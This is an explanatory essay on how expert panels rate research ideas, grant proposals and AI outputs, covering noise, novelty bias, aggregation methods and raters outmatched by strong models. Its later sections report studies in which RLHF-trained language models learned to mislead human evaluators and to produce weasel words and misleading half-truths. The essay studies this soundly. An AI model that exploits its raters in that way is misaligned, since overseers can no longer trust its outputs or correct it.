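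The experts' errors seem to come more from guessing than from a shared wrong theory. Their votes matched the majority 75.1 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time, so the experts agreed only a little more than chance. There are also signs of a shared mistake, since the experts often preferred the more mathematical of two ideas when it was the worse one. However, Wen and colleagues looked for this only in pairs where the more mathematical idea had lost, which makes any preference for mathematics look more harmful than it is.

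The results could be predicted to some extent. Wen and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, seven more than the experts. That lead is too small to prove much, but the model was also right on 77 percent of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is unlikely to be luck. Before the training it had done no better than chance. Practice with clear feedback, Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trusting an intuition, seems to have made the difference, and no human reviewer has had 6,000 results to learn from in this way.

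Newer work has extended the result for models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used Wen and colleagues' private test set to help show that its trained models generalized to new domains. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, found that newer models predict the scores of machine-learning experiments more accurately than older ones.

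The newest result for human experts is as poor as the old one. It comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and records which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), experts picked the right result 48.5 percent of the time, and did no better when they were highly confident (49.3 percent). A majority vote of 15 experts was right 24 times out of 50. According to the paper, pooling their votes didn't help because the experts share an error. That may be so, but a majority of people guessing independently would also be right about half the time, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the experts shared an error or simply lacked knowledge.

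### When novelty costs marks

The Stanford reviewers gave AI ideas too much credit for seeming new. An older experiment on grant proposals found something close to the opposite. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, helped a US medical school run a competition for research on a group of hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside that field and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

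Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by checking how many combinations of its keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but a lot lowered it. This effect was about as large as evaluators' tendency to be harsher on proposals close to their own speciality, which was worth 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. Scores typically varied by 1.7 points, after allowing for differences in evaluators' generosity and proposals' strength.

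The evidence that closeness to an evaluator's speciality lowered scores is stronger than the evidence that novelty did. Evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals, so closeness caused the lower scores. Because novelty can't be assigned this way, Boudreau and colleagues could only adjust for other differences between proposals. They concede that very novel ideas may be worse on average, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down. The experiment has no data on outcomes that could settle the question.

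Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) partly answered this question in *Bias against novelty in science* by tracking citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. Highly novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals than their later impact would suggest, and they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. Researchers in other fields eventually cited them more than usual, but those in the paper's own field did not. So the people best qualified to review a novel paper seem to be among the last to see its value. But the data cover only published papers, so they leave out the very novel ideas that came to nothing, which are the ones Boudreau and colleagues were worried about.

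Not every later study has found the same thing. In 2022, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues looked at submissions to 49 journals and found that editors were more likely to accept papers with unusual combinations of references. Journal submissions already contain results, whereas the medical school's evaluators had only an idea and a hypothesis. A strange idea may be easier to accept once there is evidence that it works.

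The grant experiment and the Stanford studies conflict less than they seem to. Novelty in the Stanford studies was the reviewer's impression, while in the grant experiment it was a property of the proposal, whether or not evaluators noticed it. A reviewer can like ideas that seem new to her and still dislike those furthest from anything published, because they may seem confused. Ideas about prompting that borrow from earlier papers are probably only mildly novel, and mild novelty raised scores in the grant experiment too.

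An idea's apparent novelty is also a poor predictor of whether it works. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve on methods from research competitions. Ratings of the novelty of the agents' methods had a correlation of −0.06 with the methods' performance. This makes the novelty ratings a poor guide to what to fund, but as Zhang and colleagues note, it doesn't make them wrong, since a new method can fail.

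### Ideas that nobody was about to have

If experts mark down ideas far from the literature, a computer might be able to search for those ideas instead. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried this with 16,068 papers about language models. They had a language model break each paper into short statements of technique, then grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". An average paper uses about three atoms, and they treat a new set of three as a new research direction.

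They trained two small models to score such sets. The first learned which atoms tend to occur together in a paper, and its score is called coherence. The second learned which atoms go together in one researcher's body of work. For any set of atoms, it finds the researchers whose past work is the closest match, and if even they are far away, the set counts as unavailable, meaning that nobody in the field is likely to think of it. The final score combines the two:

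F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Both quantities are in standard deviations from the average, and β sets the balance between them. Artiles and colleagues mostly used 0.7. At that value, a set that is 3 above average for coherence and average for unavailability scores 0.9. A set that is 1 above average for coherence and 2 above for unavailability ranks higher, with a score of 1.7. The researchers scored all 3.35 million possible sets, kept the top 300, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write each one up as a proposal.

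Ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees each read four proposals: an alien one, one from atoms Claude chose, one from atoms Gemini (a Google model) chose, and one from atoms drawn at random. Claude wrote up all of them. For overall quality, the alien ideas and Claude's both averaged 4.03, the random ones 3.75, and Gemini's 3.68.

The tie means little, because there were only 40 reviews and one reviewer's score for an idea is mostly noise. The score for the random ideas is more interesting, because raters scored them about as highly as the combinations Gemini selected, even though nobody had checked that the random atoms belonged together. This suggests that a good enough writer can make almost any three techniques sound like a coherent plan.

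The differences between the groups of ideas were clearer after experiments than in the ratings. Artiles and colleagues put the same 40 ideas through an automated system that refines an idea, runs some experiments and writes a report. Another language model, GPT-5.5, then compared the reports without knowing their source. On a scale where 1 is the top rank and 0 the bottom, the alien ideas averaged 0.63, Claude's 0.57, Gemini's 0.50 and the random ones 0.30. The random ideas fell behind Gemini's only after the work was done, whereas at Stanford a lead that reviewers saw in the proposals disappeared after the work. The judge here was a language model, though, and human experts are not a firm standard to check it against, since pairs of experts who compared reports like these agreed only 58 percent of the time.

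Artiles and colleagues also tested whether their scores predicted which sets would appear in later papers. They rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which left 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible sets, and froze the result. They then counted how many of the 2,424 sets that appeared in 2025 papers were among the 10,000 highest-scoring sets. A random choice of 10,000 would have included about 21 of them. Ranking by coherence alone put 762 of them in the top 10,000, 35.9 times as many.

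Of those 762 sets, 733 had atoms that had already appeared together in an earlier paper, so finding them again mostly shows that researchers keep working on the same things. The 1,411 strictly new sets are a better test. Using coherence alone, the list found 29 of these, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Giving unavailability some weight (a β of 0.4) raised the number to 40, or 3.24 times chance, but the list still missed 97 percent of the new combinations. With a β of 0.6 it found 16, and with 0.9 it found none of the 2,424.

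An idea that is truly unavailable to a field should not turn up in the field's papers a year later, so the better the method works, the fewer of its ideas this test can confirm. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge this and call the test an early proxy. Publication also doesn't prove that an idea was good, because it depends on reviewers like those in the Stanford studies. Two members of the team co-founded a company that develops commercial tools for finding research ideas.

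### Which errors are noise and which are bias

The evidence sorts out roughly like this.

| What happens | Noise or bias | Which way it runs | Would more raters help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of the same idea disagree | Noise | Neither | Yes, at around 13 per idea |
| AI proposals score higher before the work than after it | Bias | For ideas that seem new | No |
| Very novel grant proposals lose marks | Probably bias | Against ideas far from the literature | No |
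| Specialists mark harshly in their own field | Bias in somebody | Against familiar topics | Only by changing the mix |
| Experts fail to forecast which method wins | Mostly noise | Slightly towards mathematical ideas | Only if they know something |

The fourth row is ambiguous because a difference between two groups of raters doesn't show which group is wrong. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that specialists see more of a proposal's faults, which would mean that outsiders are too generous. They think the specialists' rankings mean more than those of a larger, less expert group. They calculated that if only the closest specialists had ranked the proposals, the proposals would have moved by more than 30 places out of 150 on average.

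The two biases about novelty don't cancel out, because they affect different ideas. One leads reviewers to overrate proposals that look fresh but turn out ordinary, and the other leads them to underrate proposals so far from the literature that they are hard to place. Even though its average score for all proposals could be exactly right, a panel with both biases would fund too many of the first kind and too few of the second.

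## How panels deal with judgements nobody can justify

On many panels, one member thinks an output is excellent, another thinks it is poor, and neither can give a reason that persuades the other. The panel still has to produce a score. It can have its members discuss the output, count only the judgements members feel sure of, combine their scores without asking for reasons, or let the most convinced member decide.

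Each choice rests on a different guess about why the members disagree. Discussion helps if one member has noticed something the others missed and can put it into words. Counting only confident judgements works if raters know when they are right. Averaging works if the disagreement is mostly noise. Letting one member decide makes sense only if she sees something real that she cannot explain, because averaging would obscure it.

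### Discussing and filtering

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) combined discussion with filtering to build a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them, with four researchers assigned to each question.

The four researchers first had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. They then split into two pairs, discussed the proposals for an hour, and revised their individual scores.

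To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This is sensible because people who have just talked may agree for bad reasons. In 2017, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues ran four mock panels on real grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and found that discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but increased the differences between panels.

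The table shows how often researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal when choosing between two for the same question, excluding ties. If they had guessed, they would be expected to agree 50 percent of the time.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53 to 68 percent, which combines the effects of discussion and filtering. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Agreement on strong-confidence judgements rose by nine points, but that could easily be chance, with only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. More than half of the 58 came from one researcher, who agreed with the other pair 62 percent of the time, barely above the 59 percent for all her judgements before discussion.

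Discussion may still have had an effect that averaging can't reproduce. When Baig and colleagues averaged the strong-confidence scores from before the discussion with the partner's scores, agreement was only 57 percent. Talking may also have changed which judgements counted as confident. A researcher who learned that she had misread a proposal could lower her confidence, which would remove her judgement from the strong group.

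Agreement rose further, to 83 percent, when Baig and colleagues also required the researcher's two scores to differ by at least two points. But only 18 pairs were left, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 59 to 96 percent.

### Where the 92 pairs and the 77 percent come from

Eighteen pairs are too few to test a model on, so Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They built the test in three steps.

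1. They took each researcher's revised scores for the questions on which she reported strong confidence.
2. They paired up all the proposals she had scored on those questions and kept the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Her preference became the correct answer. This gave 166 pairs.
3. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so they allowed each proposal at most ten. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals.

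In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other pair for that question. Suppose the original researcher gave the proposals a 4 and a 2. Drawn scores of 3 and 2 would count as agreement, and 2 and 3 as disagreement. On the 85 pairs that could be compared without a tie, the drawn scores agreed with the original preference 77 percent of the time.

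Baig and colleagues use that figure as their estimate of expert performance, though they think it is slightly too low because some people score more generously than others. In their shorter account of the work, they also give a figure of 83 percent for the 50 of the 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. It matches the earlier 83 percent only by coincidence.

The estimate also depends on which pairs they kept. Dropping the surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule gave estimates from 70 to 82 percent. Leaving out the four most common proposals altogether gave about 70 percent on 52 pairs. Of the 92 correct answers, 38 come from one researcher's preferences, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts her taste. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the answers.

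### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
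| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Discussion can clear up a misreading, a confusing sentence or a gap in someone's reading, which account for about a third of the disagreements. Another 44 percent arise because raters have different expectations or weigh criteria differently. Discussion can reveal these differences, but it can't settle whether a technique will work or how much novelty should count.

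The list has no entry for a researcher who liked a proposal but couldn't say why. It comes from transcripts, which record only what people said, and a researcher in that position would probably have said something. The model would then have classified her disagreement under whatever reason she gave, or under "other". We therefore can't tell how many of the disagreements involved a judgement the researcher couldn't explain.

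### What filtering throws away

With four researchers, 45 questions and three possible pairs of proposals per question, there were 540 pairwise judgements. Only 19 passed the filters for strong confidence and a two-point gap. Some of this loss was intended, because researchers were told to expect many near-ties and that a few clear preferences were better than forced ones.

But the loss probably isn't random. A researcher might think a strange proposal is the best of the three without being able to explain why. If she then spends an hour with a colleague who has reasons for preferring another, she may well lower her confidence or move her score closer to his, and either change can remove her judgement from the test. Baig and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If it was common, the 77 percent mostly describes proposals whose merits or faults are easy to point out, and is least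 informative about cases where raters can't explain their judgements.

The filters arguably removed nothing of value. In every other group of judgements in the table, experts agreed 42 to 59 percent of the time, which is close to chance. It is unfair to mark a model wrong for disagreeing with one expert when a second expert would disagree with her about half the time.

When building a test, it is right to discard judgements that other experts don't share, but this doesn't show that those judgements were wrong. If one researcher sees the merit of a proposal and her colleagues are guessing, they will agree with her about half the time, just as they would if she were guessing too. Agreement can't distinguish the two cases, and these proposals have no recorded outcomes to check against. Filtering by agreement therefore suits a panel that wants to know what experts reliably share, but it is a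 poor way to find the rare proposal whose merit only one expert sees. A panel that filters should at least report how many judgements it dropped.

### Delphi and IDEA

Older procedures try to keep the benefits of discussion without letting the most talkative member dominate. Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes one of these, the Delphi method, which they developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The panel members answer a questionnaire alone and never debate face to face. The organisers then tell them the median answer and the range of the middle half of the answers, and everyone answers again. The median after the last round is the panel's answer.

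Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested this on students with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between the first two rounds, the group's median changed on 140 questions and improved on 89 of them (64 percent). Ordinary discussion did less well. In one experiment, the questionnaire was more accurate than a face-to-face group on 13 of 20 questions, which could be luck. In another, small groups talked after a round of feedback and then answered individually, and the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Showing the group written reasons from people with outlying answers did not make the answers more accurate.

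The group's answer improved because it moved towards the students who knew more. Those who kept their first answer had been more accurate to begin with, on average, and the others tended to move towards the median. This is not a reason to trust a lone dissenter, because most of the students who kept their answer were already close to the median.

Dalkey also found that answers moved toward the median much more strongly than toward the truth, so a given level of agreement in the second round was weaker evidence of accuracy than the same level in the first. If a panel reports only its final agreement, readers cannot see how far the answers converged between rounds.

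The IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") includes a discussion among the experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. Each expert privately gives a best guess with a plausible range. The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator. Each gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to reach a consensus. Baig and colleagues describe their own procedure as similar.

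Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and that feedback and discussion improved both kinds of estimate. Discussion did better here than in Dalkey's study, perhaps because a question about telephones is hard to misread and none of his students had special evidence to share. Research proposals give people more to clear up, as the transcripts from TASTE show.

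IDEA requires a rater to give a number but not to defend it, which is useful when she can't explain her judgement. She can repeat the number in the second round whatever the others said. However, IDEA is meant for questions of fact, not value judgements. A panel could use it to deal with differing expectations by estimating the chance that a proposed technique will beat the existing one, but it would not help the panel agree on how much novelty should count.

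### Scoring without reasons

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed measuring creativity without defining criteria for it. In her Consensual Assessment Technique, people who know a field independently score a set of works for creativity, each using their own idea of what the word means. They compare the works with one another rather than with an outside standard, and each judge sees them in a different random order. If the judges agree well enough, each work's score is the average of its ratings.

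Researchers still use the technique. In *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026) took drawings, mathematical solutions and stories by professionals in the creative industries, about ten of each. Four judges had scored them without a rubric and without knowing who made them. The judges agreed most about the drawings and least about the stories. The researchers then had ChatGPT score the same works 20 times, also without a rubric. Even its least consistent run agreed with the panel about as closely as another human judge, though its scores were higher than the judges'.

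Amabile's technique treats a work as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. It therefore uses agreement, which normally shows only reliability, as most of the evidence for validity too. This is defensible for a drawing, where it is hard to say what else creativity would consist of, but much less so for a research idea, which may fail however many experts like it.

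Judges can also make pairwise comparisons instead of giving scores. Organisers of this method, called comparative judgement, often use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, to turn the choices into a scale. The model gives every work a strength, and the chance that judges prefer work A to work B is

A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose judges compare each pair of three designs 15 times. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times and A beats C 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/6 and 2/3 both equal 10/15, and 4/5 equals 12/15. Suppose a fourth design, D, is compared only with C and wins eight times out of nine. Its strength is 8, so the model predicts that D would beat A two-thirds of the time, though no judge has compared them.

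The model assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality. But if judges notice clarity in one pair and ambition in another, A could beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 10 times out of 15. Each design then has the same number of wins, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair. The organisers can detect the problem by comparing these predictions with the actual choices, but not from the ranking alone.

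Comparative judgement can produce high agreement. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report in *The black box of AI assessment* that two people comparing pieces of children's creative writing choose the same one about 85 percent of the time, and that AI judges agree with people 82 to 83 percent of the time. Most of the big disagreements they examined came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. Their company, No More Marking, sells this kind of assessment to schools.

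The contrast with the 53 percent in TASTE does not show that comparing works better than scoring. Pieces of children's writing can differ greatly in quality, and a teacher may have read thousands of them. The safety researchers, however, were comparing proposals that one AI system had written and filtered for quality.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Averages and majority votes override a minority that knows better. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for finding such a minority without asking anyone for a reason. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

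The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the rule picks it even if most people vote yes.

A hypothetical vote on a strange Go move shows why this can work. Suppose professionals believe that one in five such moves is good. They also know that 30 percent of professionals would approve of a good one and 5 percent would approve of a bad one. Ten professionals vote, and three approve.

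- By Bayes' rule, a professional who approves should put the chance that the move is good at 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 60 percent. She then expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5, or 20 percent, of her colleagues to approve.
- One who disapproves should put it at 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 16 percent. He expects about 9 percent to approve.

The average prediction is (3 × 20 + 7 × 9) / 10, or about 12 percent. Actual approval is 30 percent, so under the rule the move counts as good, even though seven of the ten raters did not approve of it. Every rater's prediction lies between 5 and 30 percent because none of them is certain whether the move is good or bad. Approval therefore tends to be higher than the average prediction if the move is good, and lower if it is bad.

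Prelec and his colleagues tried the rule on 490 questions with known answers, on subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote.

Raters who can't explain a judgement can often still predict how their colleagues will react to it, so they may be able to supply the predictions the rule needs. But the rule depends on the minority differing from the majority because it has better information. Suppose the three who approved just liked flashy moves, and their colleagues didn't know that this taste was common. The votes and predictions could be the same as if the three had seen real merit, and the rule would pick the wrong answer. The rule also can't identify a good move that none of the ten professionals approves of, because zero approval can't exceed any prediction.

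### Golden tickets and lotteries

Some organisations let one enthusiast overrule the rest. The Villum Foundation in Denmark gives reviewers in its Villum Experiment programme a "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer fund an application whatever the others think. Andrey Malenko and colleagues found that leading venture capital firms often let a single partner push through an early investment, but want broader agreement for later and larger ones. The argument is that a few early investments make most of the money, so missing one of them costs more than backing several failures.

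This shows what investors do but not whether it works, and there is little published evidence on how golden-ticket projects turn out. The expected loss in quality is easier to estimate. Suppose five reviewers read the same 50 proposals, the reliability of a single reviewer is 0.25, and reviewers' scores agree only because they all partly reflect quality. The proposal with the highest average score will then be about 1.8 standard deviations better than the typical proposal. One reviewer's favourite will be only about 1.1 standard deviations better, because more of its score is luck.

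A golden ticket therefore lowers the expected quality of what gets funded, unless some of what the calculation counts as noise peculiar to one reviewer is really insight. A record of the reviewer's past picks could help show which it is. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues note that in a forecasting tournament, past performance on similar questions identified the most valuable experts. Where such records exist, a funder could give its tickets to reviewers whose past picks turned out well.

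A partial lottery doesn't rely on any one reviewer's enthusiasm. Reviewers reject the weak applications, sometimes fund the clear winners, and choose among the rest at random. This assumes that they can recognise bad applications but can't rank the decent ones.

Evidence from the NIH roughly supports that assumption. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 funded grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15 percent fewer citations. In 2016, Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the grants that scored in the top fifth and found that, within that group, scores poorly predicted which grants would be productive. Neither study could include proposals that the NIH turned down.

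The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer grants since 2013. In a later survey, 63 percent of the applicants who replied thought a lottery was acceptable for those grants, and 25 percent did not. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022, and has since reported that the grants go to a wider range of people and institutions. Neither result shows that lotteries select better research.

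An output that nobody can justify benefits from a lottery only if it passes the first review. Reviewers who mark down strange outputs will remove some of them before the draw. A lenient first review would let more of them through, along with more bad ones.

### Three chess experts and one booklet

Chess puzzles are a rare case where experts chose AI outputs and published their reasons. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to compose positions with a single winning move that a chess engine finds only after a deep search. Strong players helped choose the best ones for a booklet. A chess engine can check that the winning move works, but not whether the puzzle is beautiful. Feng and colleagues note that even experts find it hard to say why a combination is beautiful.

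Eight strong players rated 40 puzzles for creativity on a scale from 0 to 3. The booklet's puzzles averaged 2.48, puzzles from chess books 2.39, and ordinary puzzles from the website Lichess 1.70. With ten puzzles from each source, the booklet's small lead over the books means little, but its lead over the ordinary puzzles is large.

Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, sent a booklet of chess puzzles to three well-known chess authors: Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. They asked each to choose favourites and explain their appeal. All three praised the same puzzle, in which White leaves both rooks where Black can take them, then brings the queen back into the far corner, where it attacks along the diagonal and guards against checks.

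Their reasons for liking that puzzle overlapped too. All three found the sacrifice unnatural and admired the long queen move. Any chess player can check these reasons, because both features are visible on the board.

The experts' highlighted choices overlapped only on that puzzle. Avni picked three others, Levitt two and Sadler three. Requiring agreement would have left one puzzle, but Veeriah and colleagues published all nine, in effect giving each expert several golden tickets.

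The experts gave detailed reasons for some of their individual choices. Levitt judged one puzzle good on geometry, flow and depth but weak on paradox, and suggested how a composer might improve it. Other reasons were less specific. Sadler called one puzzle extremely surprising and another "a lovely combination of themes". But the model's training had rewarded counter-intuitive solutions, and the booklet was arranged by theme, so he could have said much the same about many puzzles he passed over. His descriptions therefore don't explain why he chose those two.

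Sadler also said that he loses interest in a puzzle if one side's pieces are clearly misplaced. Yet he praised the puzzle with the two rooks, in which Veeriah and colleagues describe White's queen as misplaced. He highlighted a second puzzle in which he said a rook and a queen "make a poor impression". He had never seen the second puzzle's combination of ideas before, and that seems to have mattered more to him than his own rule.

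## What ratings cannot distinguish once outputs are better than the raters

Every way of combining ratings relies on at least one rater being able to tell a better output from a worse one. As AI systems improve, they may produce outputs that no available rater can tell apart in this way. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how raters who know less than the model may mark down a correct answer because they don't understand it, or reward a wrong one because it looks convincing.

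### A rater with a ceiling

A simple model shows what this does to scores. It is an illustration, not a description of any real panel. Each output has a quality q and a surface appeal a, such as confident prose. The rater perceives quality only up to a limit L, and each rating contains random noise e, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1:

rating = min(q, L) + a + e

When she rates two outputs, the difference between her scores is the gap she perceives, d, plus the difference between two independent noise terms. The variances of those terms add up to 2, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that she scores the better output higher is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

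- If both outputs are below her limit, one unit apart and equally appealing, d is 1. She ranks them correctly Φ(0.71), or 76 percent, of the time.
- If both are above her limit and equally appealing, d is 0 and she is right 50 percent of the time.
- If both are above her limit and the worse one has half a unit more appeal, d is −0.5. She is right Φ(−0.35), or 36 percent, of the time, so a coin would serve her better.

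Averaging k raters with the same limit divides the noise by √k, which changes the formula to Φ(d√k/√2).

| Raters | Both below the limit | Both above | Both above, worse one more appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 50% | 36% |
| 9 | 98% | 50% | 14% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 50% | 4% |

Adding raters only makes it easier to detect the sign of d, the average gap they perceive between two outputs. If d is zero, there is no sign to detect, and if d is negative, a larger panel is wrong more often. A more able rater helps, but the other raters can dilute her judgment. If one rater in a panel of nine has a higher limit and perceives the full gap of one unit while the other eight perceive none, the average perceived gap is a ninth of a unit. The panel is then right 59 percent of the time, while she would be right 76 percent of the time on her own.

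Suppose two developers each release five versions of a system, and raters with a limit of 5 score them all. One developer's system keeps improving, while the other's stops improving after version 3.

| Version | Quality, improving system | Quality, stalled system | Average rating of either, constant appeal | Average rating of either, appeal rising by 0.5 a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
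| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Ratings cannot distinguish a developer whose system is improving from one whose system has stalled. A system that improves without becoming more appealing to raters seems to have plateaued, and a stalled system seems to be improving if its appeal rises.

Real raters presumably lose sensitivity gradually rather than at a sharp limit, and the limit may be high for clarity and low for correctness. They may also do worse than the model predicts, because a rater who marks down whatever she can't follow will be wrong more than half the time about outputs above her limit, even when the outputs are equally appealing.

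### Training on approval

Outputs are likely to become more appealing to raters because developers train models on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the language model to earn high predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects raters, using small models of about 7 billion parameters and two tasks with known answers: questions about a long passage and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run, and were paid more for being right.

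| Task and what the training rewarded | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: predicted ratings for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and tested them slightly more, so they weren't putting in less effort. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators thought of.

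In an appendix, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. They conclude that flaws in the other rewards had led the models to exploit human weaknesses.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. Wen maintains that the setup was realistic, according to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a post about the critique. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

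Because of the bugs, the table is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The bugs matter less to the question of how reliable ratings are, because evaluators who were trying hard approved far more wrong answers from one version than from another, whatever made the models write differently.

Satisfaction can also rise while the content gets worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80 percent of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction score, an increase of 48 percent. In one of the three test sets, the same training made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths all more common.

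### Strong work in front of reviewers

Few studies have tested how well experts judge work better than their own, because such studies require someone who knows the right answer. The closest examples come from mathematics and from the review of AI-written papers.

In *IMProofBench* (2025), experts graded AI solutions to research-level problems. Some models surprised the graders by taking new approaches to known problems. One grader had not known the models' correct solution, "even though it is relatively fundamental". This grader would not have predicted or produced the solution but could still recognize that it was correct. But different models sometimes arrived at the same shortcut independently, and a user who sees several parallel arguments may mistake them for a consensus.

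Reading a finished paper can be almost useless for finding hidden flaws. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI-produced research in which half the cases were sound and half were not. Judgements based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7 percent of the time, and access to records of the work raised that to 81.5 percent. The auditors were equally skilled in both cases, but the records gave them information that expertise in reading papers could not supply.

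AI judges also make mistakes, and they tend to err towards approval. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), they passed about 74 percent of research proposals that conference reviewers had scored as unsound. Adding more judges doesn't help much when they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If every pair's errors have the same correlation ρ, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8ρ) votes, so two votes corresponds to a ρ of 0.44. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be worth about 2.3 votes.

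### Critiques and evidence

Raters could instead get help from an AI system that looks for faults. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. Pooling helped because the systems missed partly different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting something from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have scored very well.

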